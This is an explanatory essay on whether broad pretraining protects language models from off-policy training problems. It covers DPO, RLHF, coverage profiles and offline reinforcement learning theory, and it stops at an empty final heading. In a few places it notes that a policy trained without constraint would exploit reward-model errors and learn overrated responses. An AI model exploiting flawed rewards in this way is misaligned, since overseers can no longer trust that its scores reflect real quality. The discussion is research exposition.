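# Does Broad Pretraining Make Language Models Immune to Off-Policy Training Problems?

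## Off-policy data and the case for not worrying about it

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates a response by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Developers then tune it on much smaller sets of example responses so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. People write some of these examples, and other language models write many of the rest. Nathan Lambert says in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* that leading models now need such model-written, or synthetic, data to reach the frontier.

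In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source: people, other models, an older copy of the model, or the same model under a different prompt. Off-model data include only text from a different model. In robotics and games, learning from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour tends to work less well than learning by interaction. One view holds that language models are largely exempt from this problem because they have seen so much text in pretraining that nothing in a tuning set is truly foreign to them.

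### How preference training works

Tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. They then use preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as preferred.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score $r(x,y)$. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which sets the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that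 score well. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi_\theta$ has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$. Sampling from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and inverting the ratio would give a different number. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the divergence is penalized. The penalty is necessary because the reward model makes mistakes, and an unconstrained policy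 would learn to exploit them.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. They showed that the policy itself can play that part, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ as its implied reward: a response counts as good to the extent that training has raised its probability above the reference model's. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). With $\rho(y)$ as shorthand for the fraction $\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, it reads

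$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y^+)-\beta\log\rho(y^-)\big).$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the dispreferred one $y^-$. At the start of training both fractions equal 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of $y^+$ and halves that of $y^-$, with $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, the bracket rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update pushes the probability of $y^+$ up and that of $y^-$ down, and pushes harder on pairs where the implied reward is still higher for $y^-$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms.

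The formula has no term for where $y^+$ and $y^-$ came from. When they introduced the method, Rafailov and colleagues expected the pairs to be sampled from the reference model, but they also allowed reusing public datasets. In that case, they advised SFT on the preferred responses first, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

### Who wrote the responses, and whether they change

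Discussions of preference training often merge the on-policy/off-policy distinction, which concerns who wrote the responses, with the online/offline distinction, which concerns whether the data change during training. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while in online training the model keeps producing new responses for a person, a reward model or another language model to score.

All four combinations occur, though one barely does. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran DPO online and on-policy. At every step the current model wrote two responses, a larger language model picked the better one, and the current model was updated on that pair. The usual form of DPO is the opposite, and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes its data as "purely offline and off-policy". In an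 early example, *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a close relative of DPO to tune T5 models on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written.

Training can also be online and off-policy. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) let some processors generate responses while others updated the model. This saves time, but every response comes from a slightly outdated copy of the model. Guo and colleagues described off-policy online training as seldom used in early 2024, but that has changed. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call asynchronous training increasingly central to post-training and test it with responses up to 128 updates old.

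The remaining combination is offline and on-policy. In one experimental setting, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaced the responses in a preference dataset with ones that the model itself had generated before training. These data are on-policy only for the first update, because the model then changes while the data stay fixed.

Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift, which exists when the data came from a source other than the model, from a gradual shift, which develops as training moves the model away from its starting point. SFT on the preferred responses reduces the initial shift but not the gradual one. The meanings of "offline" and "off-policy" vary across this literature. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* reserves "offline" for the dataset's original responses and calls the model's own earlier samples "off-policy". *Towards a Unified View of Preference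 Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that some researchers even class RLHF as offline if its reward model stays fixed.

### Why lessons from robotics and games may not carry over

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, asked whether the superiority of online training was not already obvious from the reinforcement learning literature. They thought not, mainly because of where the reward comes from. A robot that practises grasping a cup finds out each time whether it has the cup. A language model in online RLHF finds out only what a reward model predicts, and that reward model learned from the same preference pairs that an offline method would use directly. Fresh responses bring no fresh human judgement. If the quality of the reward signal is what limits RLHF, the online advantage could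 be small. Tang and colleagues added that many RLHF methods treat a response as a single decision and penalise departure from a reference model, which may also change how severe the off-policy problem is. (Their experiments did then show an online advantage, and larger models did not remove it.)

Others had reasoned similarly. Tajwar and colleagues classified on-policy preference tuning with a learned reward model as a kind of offline reinforcement learning. In 2024, Bagnell, Sun and colleagues reported that earlier researchers had presented online reinforcement learning and offline methods such as DPO as equivalent because both start from the same preference data.

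However, this argument is only about labels. It doesn't settle whether it matters who or what wrote the responses. On that question, the case for not worrying has to rest on pretraining and the structure of the task. Its strongest form consists of four claims, which researchers tend to state or rely on one at a time, sometimes for quite different purposes.

### Claim 1: every text has some probability

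A language model computes its next-token probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs exactly zero. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is never zero either, and the model could in principle produce any response. Rafailov and colleagues assume in one of their proofs that the reference model gives every answer positive probability. Without this property, the fractions in the DPO loss could have a zero in the denominator.

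This is hard to dispute mathematically, but its practical importance depends on the size of the probabilities, since a model can give a response a positive probability and still never produce it in a billion attempts. The claim would matter much less in practice if models gave other writers' text vastly less probability than their own. Guo and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, and found that it gave significantly lower probabilities to summaries by PaLM 2 S, a much newer model, than to its own. They compared the probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where a gap of 20 would mean a factor of nearly 500 million. Still, a small, old model is a weak test of what modern pretraining covers, and the probability of a whole response also falls with its length.

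In Tajwar and colleagues' analysis, offline supervised methods can work well when the best responses are already likely under the reference model, and on-policy sampling generally helps when they are not.

### Claim 2: fine-tuning starts from a good model and moves it little

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make this argument most clearly in *Back to Basics*. Reinforcement learning in games often starts from a random policy, which makes large, erratic updates a danger, but a language model after pretraining and SFT already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. As evidence, they looked at proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, which cuts off ("clips") an update when the current model's probability for a token strays too far from that of a slightly older copy. Clipping affected under 5% of the loss on average, and switching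 it off made no meaningful difference. They concluded that training stays close to on-policy.

If that is right, data that suit the model at the start of tuning should still roughly suit it at the end. But Ahmadian and colleagues were arguing for simpler online training, not defending off-policy preference data, and their preferred online method outperformed DPO on every dataset and model they tried. The clipping rate also measures only movement from one round to the next. Many small moves can add up to a large one, and the rate doesn't measure the distance between the model and some other writer.

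Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this more directly by letting the data go stale on purpose. They had a model write between 1 and 64 batches of responses at a time and train on all of them before writing more. With PPO, two batches worked about as well as one, but results worsened as the number rose further. Online DPO held up best, and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters tolerated stale data better than one with 410 million. These results fit the claim for short delays and for larger models, but fit it poorly for long delays with PPO. Huang and colleagues describe how heavy delay causes problems in their algorithms, which weight each old response by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the model that wrote it. The weights become extremely uneven, and a handful of responses dominate the update.

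Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, agree that broad pretraining produces a robust model but draw the opposite conclusion, that tuning data should stay close to what the model already assigns high probability, so as not to damage it. For each instruction, they gathered correct responses from several models and kept those that the model being trained rated most probable. SFT on this selection beat SFT on responses from the strongest model in the pool by up to 13.8 percentage points.

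### Claim 3: pretrained features carry the lesson over

Pretraining leaves a model with internal features that represent things like politeness, toxicity or arithmetic errors. The hope is that what the model learns about such a feature from text it didn't write will also apply to text it does write. For example, if it learns from other writers' answers that raters prefer frankness, its own answers should become franker too, however different the other writers' style.

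Sergey Levine proposed a version of this in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, a post from soon after ChatGPT's release. He suggested that if a pretrained model already represents a concept such as a customer's mood, offline reinforcement learning on a fairly small set of human conversations might be enough to train a good support agent. Levine was thinking of long dialogues with a goal rather than preference tuning, and he added that it was still unclear how much pretraining reduces the data needed.

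Zhao and colleagues claimed that preference data from another model work well enough that collecting new data is unnecessary. Judged by a ranking model against human-written summaries, their model won 45% of the time after SFT, 82.9% after training on other models' summaries, and 86.2% after training on its own summaries in pairs labelled by the ranking model. But the same ranking model both labelled those pairs and judged the results. When a separate reward model labelled the pairs instead, the figure for the model's own summaries was 82.4%, and the advantage over off-policy data disappeared. Training on other models' text was less stable, however. The summaries kept getting longer and never settled, which Zhao and colleagues suspected was an effect of the unfamiliar text. The 82.9% comes from a checkpoint they selected with the ranking model.

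To count against this claim, an experiment should change only who wrote the training data. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, comes close. DPO on the model's own responses improved EuroLLM-9B in 10 of 14 settings. With responses from another model, aya-3B, it improved by at most 1.7 points, and results were often flat or slightly negative. *CroCo* attributes the gap to authorship rather than quality, but aya-3B is a third the size of EuroLLM-9B, so weaker responses could explain some of the gap. The evidence is also mixed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that on-policy data were three times as effective as a static dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

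### Claim 4: scoring whole responses prevents error build-up

A standard reason to distrust off-policy data in robotics and games is that errors build up. For example, a car trained to steer from recordings of a skilled driver might make a small mistake that takes it to a part of the road where the driver never was. The recordings don't show how to steer from there, so the car's next mistake is larger.

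The case for not worrying about off-policy data rests on a premise from Ahmadian and colleagues. In preference training, the reward arrives only once the response is complete, so they treat the entire response as one action and the prompt as the only state. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit. The model can't drift into unfamiliar states in this setup, because the user supplies the prompt and the episode ends after the model's single action. They found that ignoring partial responses in this way preserved performance.

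But every response in those tests of online training came from the model itself. A model that trains on its own text has already seen how its own answers begin, including the mistakes, so good results there don't show what happens when it trains on answers that somebody else began. Whatever the scoring method, the model still generates one token at a time, conditioning each on the tokens it has already produced. Good evidence of an off-policy problem would be a model that continues another writer's half-finished answers well but its own badly, with a gap that grows with length. The claim is even harder to defend for conversations and tool use over many turns, because the model's early messages affect what it has to respond to next.

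## What pretraining covers and what it misses

The first claim in the case for not worrying, that a language model gives every text some probability, follows from the formula for the softmax, which turns the network's score $z_i$ for each token $i$ into a probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An exponential is always positive, so $p_i$ is never zero. (Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which does set some probabilities to zero, but the underlying model still has the property.)

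However, this property doesn't come from pretraining, because a network with random weights has it too. If such a network spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each possible 200-token response would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{940}$. Pretraining can change the size of these probabilities.

The chance of seeing a response with probability $p$ at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a billion, a million samples give a chance of about 0.1%, and it takes about 3 billion to reach 95%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, call correct answers deep in the low-probability tail "effectively invisible". Online reinforcement learning can do little with them. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, makes no update unless the batch contains a correct answer (Huang,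 Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*).

SFT doesn't have this problem, because the developer supplies the text. Training raises a token's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so the push is strongest for unlikely tokens. SFT can therefore teach text the model rarely produces, which is often why developers use off-policy data. Low probability alone is not an argument against such data, but it does indicate how much the model would have to change before it produced the text unaided.

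### Small gaps multiply with length

If one model gives each token of a response 1.05 times the probability that another model gives it, their probabilities for a 200-token response differ by a factor of $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. For a 400-token response, the factor is about 300 million.

This assumes that the difference always goes in the same direction. If each token were equally likely to favour either model, the typical gap after 200 tokens would be only about a factor of 2. But there is reason to expect the difference to consistently favour the model that wrote the text, because its log-probabilities on that text are on average at least as high as any other model's, which is why the KL divergence is never negative.

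Real gaps can be larger than 5% per token. Wu and colleagues measured the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average probability that a model gives each token. They used problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that only the earlier version had solved. Solutions written by a third model, DeepSeek-R1, had a perplexity of 1.24 under the earlier version and 1.39 under the later one, a factor of 1.12 per token. At that rate, the probabilities that the two versions give the same 200-token text would differ by a factor of about 8 billion.

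Perplexity also depended on which model wrote the solution. On problems that neither version solved, the earlier version, which had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, gave DeepSeek-R1's solutions a perplexity of 1.82 and Claude Sonnet 4's a perplexity of 8.76. These comparisons cover few problems, and the two models' solutions may differ in format as well as in reasoning, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining makes all writers equally familiar.

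The gap per token can also widen as a response goes on. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) examines small models trained to imitate a larger one. Early in a response, the small model gave the larger model's most likely next token a probability of about 1 in 16. By 12,000 tokens, this had fallen to about 1 in 600, even though the larger model had become more predictable.

Data treated as on-policy can be slightly off-policy even when the model that generates the responses and the model being trained have identical weights. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two round numbers differently, so they can assign different probabilities to the same response. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed that these rounding errors build up over a long response, and that a number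 format with eight times the precision greatly reduced the mismatch. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that large disagreements were much more frequent in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. In such a model, a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token.

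A response can have a tiny probability without being foreign to the model. If a model gives each token of its own 200-token response a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about 4 in $10^{20}$. A useful measure has to compare the model with a baseline or add up the probabilities of all acceptable responses.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, chose a comparison. Let $\pi$ be the source of some text, such as the people who wrote a dataset, and let $\hat\pi$ be the model. The coverage profile is

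$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right].$$

To compute the profile, one draws a prompt $x$ from the prompt distribution $\mu$, has the source write a response $y$, and checks whether the model is at least $N$ times less likely than the source to write $y$. The profile is the share of responses that meet this condition, so lower values are better. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 0.03, then 3% of the source's responses are at least 100 times less likely under the model than under the source. Length alone no longer counts against the model, because a long response has a tiny probability under the source too.

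The number $N$ can also be read as a number of attempts. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a scorer keeps the best one. Suppose the source always answers well, and the model is at most $N$ times less likely than the source to write each of the source's responses. Together, those responses have a probability of at least $1/N$ under the model, so $N$ attempts will include one at least 63% of the time, and a few times $N$ attempts will almost always include one. If the model is much more than $N$ times less likely to write the good responses, the attempts will probably all miss. Chen and colleagues proved that, when the number of attempts is proportional to $N$, the shortfall in success is of the same order as $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. A good coverage profile is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to work. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows the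 minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work, though earlier experiments found that best-of-$N$ results are a good guide to how well it does.

### Why a good average can mislead

Developers usually track pretraining with cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to real text. Subtracting the part that comes from the text's own unpredictability leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, where $\pi_D$ is the source of the training data. The average here runs over text from the data, whereas the KL penalty in preference training averages over responses from the model being trained. Chen and colleagues show that, for $N>e$,

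$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

If the KL divergence is 0.5 and $N$ is 1,000, the denominator is about 5.9, so the model underrates at most 8.5% of responses by a factor of 1,000 or more. This bound is informative, but it tends to loosen as responses get longer. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, so it tends to grow in proportion to length, while the denominator does not change.

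In the example with the constant factor of 1.05, the KL divergence for 200 tokens is about 9.8. At $N=1{,}000$ the bound is 1.65, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 10% only when $N$ exceeds $10^{42}$. Yet the model assigns every response too little probability by the same factor of about 17,000, so the true profile drops to zero just beyond $N=17{,}000$, and some tens of thousands of attempts would be enough. The KL divergence is only the average of the logarithm of the ratio, and the same average could come from a moderate shortfall on every response or a severe one on a few.

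Chen and colleagues showed this with small transformers that had to find a path through a graph. They varied the number of intermediate layers in the graph from 8 to 24. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile hardly changed. About 94% of the graphs were easy, and most of the rest required a rule that the models never learned. Each extra step on those harder graphs added to the KL divergence, but the graphs remained a small, fixed share of the cases.

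Their main theorem explains why next-token prediction can produce good coverage even when cross-entropy looks bad. If a model gives a training example $N$ times less probability than the true source does, its loss on that example is higher by $\log N$. A model that did this often would fit the data so badly that training would select a different one. The argument requires only that such large underestimates be rare, so the model need not match every probability closely. The resulting coverage guarantee has no explicit dependence on sequence length, and its main term shrinks as $N$ grows. In this sense, coverage improves faster than cross-entropy as data accumulate.

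This is the best theoretical support for the first claim, since it ties broad coverage to the pretraining objective itself and not merely to the softmax. But it applies to the model that fits the data best, from a class that includes the true source. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that actual training resembles, Chen and colleagues found cases in which coverage does get worse with length. (Rescaling the size of each update removed the problem in their analysis.)

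Lowering cross-entropy can also reduce coverage. In another experiment, a model was pretrained on an even mix of three kinds of graph, then tuned on two of them. In 90% of the new examples the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. The prompt contained a clue to which rule applied, but the clue was too hard for the model to learn. KL divergence fell throughout tuning. Coverage improved at first, then deteriorated as the model's gains on the common rule made it worse at the rarer one.

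A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only two possible paths, one correct for 90% of graphs and the other for the remaining 10%, and the model can't tell which rule applies. If it splits its probability evenly, its cross-entropy is 0.69, and it underrates the correct path by a factor of 2 on every graph. If it moves to 90% and 10%, its cross-entropy falls to 0.33, but it now underrates the correct path for the rarer kind of graph by a factor of 10. At $N=5$, the coverage profile rises from 0 to 0.1. Only the rarer kind is underrated more than before, which is a bad sign for safety behaviour that a model seldom produces.

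### The data must already contain good responses

All of these results measure the model against its training data, and Chen and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the data contain good responses to the task at hand. Covering the source of the data doesn't help if that source never answers correctly. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, a model that covers it will reach correct answers too, but will need about ten times as many attempts as if the source were always correct.

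Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested something close to it in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. Most problems used one kind of story and needed between 2 and 20 operations. A second kind of story appeared only in the simplest problems, and the researchers varied how often. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model, drawing half of the problems from each kind of story and including all levels of difficulty.

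When the second kind of story made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations. These models are tiny and their corpus is narrow and synthetic, so we can't infer what share a behaviour would need in a real corpus. The result still weakens the inference from "the web contains examples of this" to "the model can readily do this". It also supports part of the optimistic view, because the 1% consisted entirely of two-operation problems, and the models combined what they learned from those with what they had learned elsewhere.

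### Raising and lowering the probability of a behaviour

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed the starting probability directly. The target behaviour was producing the line from *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates. They prepared three versions of each of four Qwen models: one unmodified, one made more likely to produce the line by SFT on a mixture of 20% copies of the line and 80% other film quotes, and one trained to avoid the line. They then trained every version by online reinforcement learning with a sparse reward, given only when the output contained the exact line. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the line before and after reinforcement learning.

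| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

A starting probability of 3.5% was enough for Qwen2-7B to reach near-perfect success, after about 40 training steps without progress. Starting probabilities below 1% gave poor results. Clay and colleagues say the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but their figures show a rise from about 0.5% to 10%, so the experiment doesn't reveal a sharp threshold.

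The zeros bear most directly on the first claim. The softmax guarantees that those models gave the line some positive probability, and zero hits in 10,000 samples are compatible with a probability of up to about 3 in 10,000, but that probability made no difference to the outcome. The line is so famous that the pretraining data of all four models almost certainly included it, yet the largest model never produced it when unmodified. A model can therefore have seen a text and still be unlikely to produce it in response to a particular prompt.

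One result in the same table favours off-policy data. On-policy training couldn't get the unmodified Qwen3-8B to produce the line at all. SFT on text that the model hadn't written raised the rate to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. Off-policy text may be the quickest way to add coverage that a model lacks.

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with an AIME problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also added a dense reward, in which another language model gave partial credit for five intermediate steps. The unmodified model solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with the dense one. The model with the raised probability started at 26.6% and reached about 86% with either reward.

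Low initial probability is therefore not a fixed limit on what reinforcement learning can teach. But the researchers had built the dense reward around the known solution to this single problem, which few tasks allow. Even with this reward, the model with the lowered probability stayed at 0%, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. That is the reward for completing all five steps without the right final answer, and also for answering 118 instead of 117. On the film quote, a reward for partial matches took the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8% but left the unmodified Qwen3-8B at zero.

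Work on larger reasoning tasks also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects among options that were already plausible under the model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examines the positions where reinforcement learning changed a model's next-token probabilities most. With one training recipe, only about 5% of the tokens that became most likely at these positions had started with a probability below 0.01, and with another almost none had. However, a response can be very unlikely even when each of its tokens is plausible. Ten tokens in a row with a probability of 1 in 20 each have a joint probability of about 1 in $10^{13}$.

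### Coverage can shrink during tuning

Later training can reduce the coverage that pretraining provides. Huang and colleagues constructed a worst case to show that this is possible. The starting model needs on average no more than 6 attempts to produce the best response. REINFORCE then steadily raises the average reward while the probability of the best response collapses, and recovering it can take exponentially many steps. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much. In their analysis, regularly replacing the reference model with the latest policy avoids the collapse.

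There are signs of milder losses in practice. Wu and colleagues gave models thousands of attempts per question on most benchmarks and counted the questions each model solved at least once. After reinforcement learning, one model failed to solve 175 questions it had solved before and solved 48 new ones, even though it had become better at answering on the first try. Larger models seem more prone to such losses. According to *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), tuning widened the coverage of the smallest models in its tests, with 3 to 4 billion parameters, by teaching them basics such as well-formed tool calls. The largest models more often lost coverage.

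When Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same dataset with SFT, which uses a fixed set of solutions, and with reinforcement learning, SFT maintained or increased the number of questions solved at least once on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. But *TailSFT* (2026) identifies settings where ordinary SFT loses more coverage than it gains on problems that the base model could already solve, and shows that training less on responses that have already improved can prevent the loss.

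### Which distribution has to cover which

So far, coverage has meant that the model can reach good responses. When training on a fixed preference dataset, it also matters whether the dataset contains useful information about the responses the trained model will give. Coverage is not symmetric, so having one of these kinds of coverage doesn't guarantee the other.

Suppose a model writes half of its answers in English and half in French, while a preference dataset contains only English answers, distributed exactly like the model's English ones. The model is then half as likely as the dataset's source to write each of the dataset's responses, so it covers the dataset almost perfectly, and three or four attempts will usually produce a response of the kind found there. But the dataset doesn't cover the model, because it contains none of the French answers, which make up half of the model's behaviour.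 This is true for any value of $N$. The softmax guarantee doesn't help, because it applies to models, and a finite dataset gives no probability to responses it leaves out.

DPO computes its loss only on the pairs in the dataset. Nothing in that loss directly controls the French answers, which might improve along with the English ones if the model represents both in similar ways, or might change in ways nobody intended. Chen and colleagues note that research on offline reinforcement learning typically uses coverage to judge a dataset, not a model. Guarantees for DPO and RLHF depend on this kind of coverage to different degrees. Pretraining can't provide it, and if anything, a broader model makes it harder to achieve, because the model can give more kinds of response that a fixed set of preference pairs leaves out.

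## What offline reinforcement learning theory predicts

A preference dataset can leave out much of what a model might write, and the DPO loss doesn't include the missing responses. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who train policies on fixed records of past behaviour, have long studied such gaps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes the core difficulty as answering "what if" questions. To outperform the behaviour in the data, a policy must do something different, and the data don't show how that would have turned out.

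Off-policy training has two main problems in robotics and games. Value estimates for untried actions can be too high, and the error can grow as new estimates build on old ones. Small imitation errors can also lead a policy into situations missing from its training data. The claim that scoring whole responses prevents error build-up depends on how far these failures carry over to language models.

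### Value estimates for untried actions

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Q-learning trains this estimate towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The target itself contains an estimate, a practice known as bootstrapping.

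Suppose ten actions are possible in $s'$, each truly worth 1, but the dataset contains only one of them, so the network has to estimate the other nine values. If its estimates range from 0.5 to 1.5, the maximum is 1.5, and the algorithm passes this inflated value back to the states that lead to $s'$, where another maximum may add another error. An agent that could act would soon try the overrated action and find that it was worth only 1, but with a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the damage to the combination of the maximum, which selects the most optimistic error, and bootstrapping, which spreads it.

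DPO avoids this problem because it has no value estimates for partial responses, no maximum over next tokens and no bootstrapped target. Methods that learn a value for every token, such as implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), must guard against it. Levine and his collaborators developed ILQL to learn, from recorded dialogues, which tokens lead to the highest long-term reward.

Preference tuning still has a one-step version of the problem, however. Any score for a response unlike those in the data is a guess, whether from a reward model or from the policy's implied reward, and training favours responses whose scores are too high. The error doesn't spread from one step to the next, but the model can still learn to write the overrated responses.

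### Small errors over long responses

SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, the roboticists' term for supervised learning of an expert's action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token.

If an imitator makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in familiar situations, it makes about $H\epsilon$ such mistakes over $H$ steps. Each one can lead to up to $H$ further mistakes if the imitator never recovers, so the total can grow as $H^2\epsilon$. If an expert labels the right action in the states the imitator reaches, the imitator learns how to recover, and the total grows only as $H\epsilon$. For language models, the closest equivalent is on-policy distillation, in which the model writes a response and a teacher scores each token. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives these as the best possible bounds, up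 to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over a 200-token response gives bounds of 40 and 0.2 mistakes, respectively.

SFT on text from other sources doesn't train a model to continue its own text, which is a serious argument against the claim that scoring whole responses prevents errors from building up.

But the quadratic growth arises partly because the older analyses measured error by counting wrong actions per step. SFT minimises the log loss, the sum of $-\log p$ over a response's tokens, which equals minus the logarithm of the whole response's probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used the fact that a low log loss limits how far the model's distribution over complete responses can be from the writer's. This distance already includes the effect of early mistakes on later ones.

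For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, and a network that uses the same weights at every step, they proved that the shortfall in reward is at most of order

$$\frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent. The length $H$ doesn't appear in the bound. If the imitator can earn reward at every step, $R$ grows in proportion to $H$, so the shortfall grows linearly, as it does for online methods. Without shared weights, there would be an extra factor of $H$. They also proved that online imitation can't do better in general without further assumptions about the policies.

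This result supports the optimistic view, because language models share weights across positions and preference tuning gives each response a single score regardless of its length. But the result requires that the network be able to represent the writer's policy, which may not be true of a small model that learns from a much larger one. Also, when the expert's answers vary, as those of people and language models do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case if reward can accumulate at every step. In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't make imitation worse. The results of their simplified tests on text generation mostly agreed but were less clear.

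The result also applies only to imitation, whereas DPO trains the model to make one response more likely relative to another. It doesn't train the model to match the writer of the preferred response, so a low DPO loss doesn't limit how far the model's distribution is from the writer's or anyone else's. Treating the response as a single action doesn't remove the effect of length, because it replaces many steps with an enormous number of possible actions, nearly all of them missing from any dataset. The guarantees for DPO depend on ratios between the probabilities of whole responses, and each token multiplies those ratios by another factor.

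### Global and local coverage

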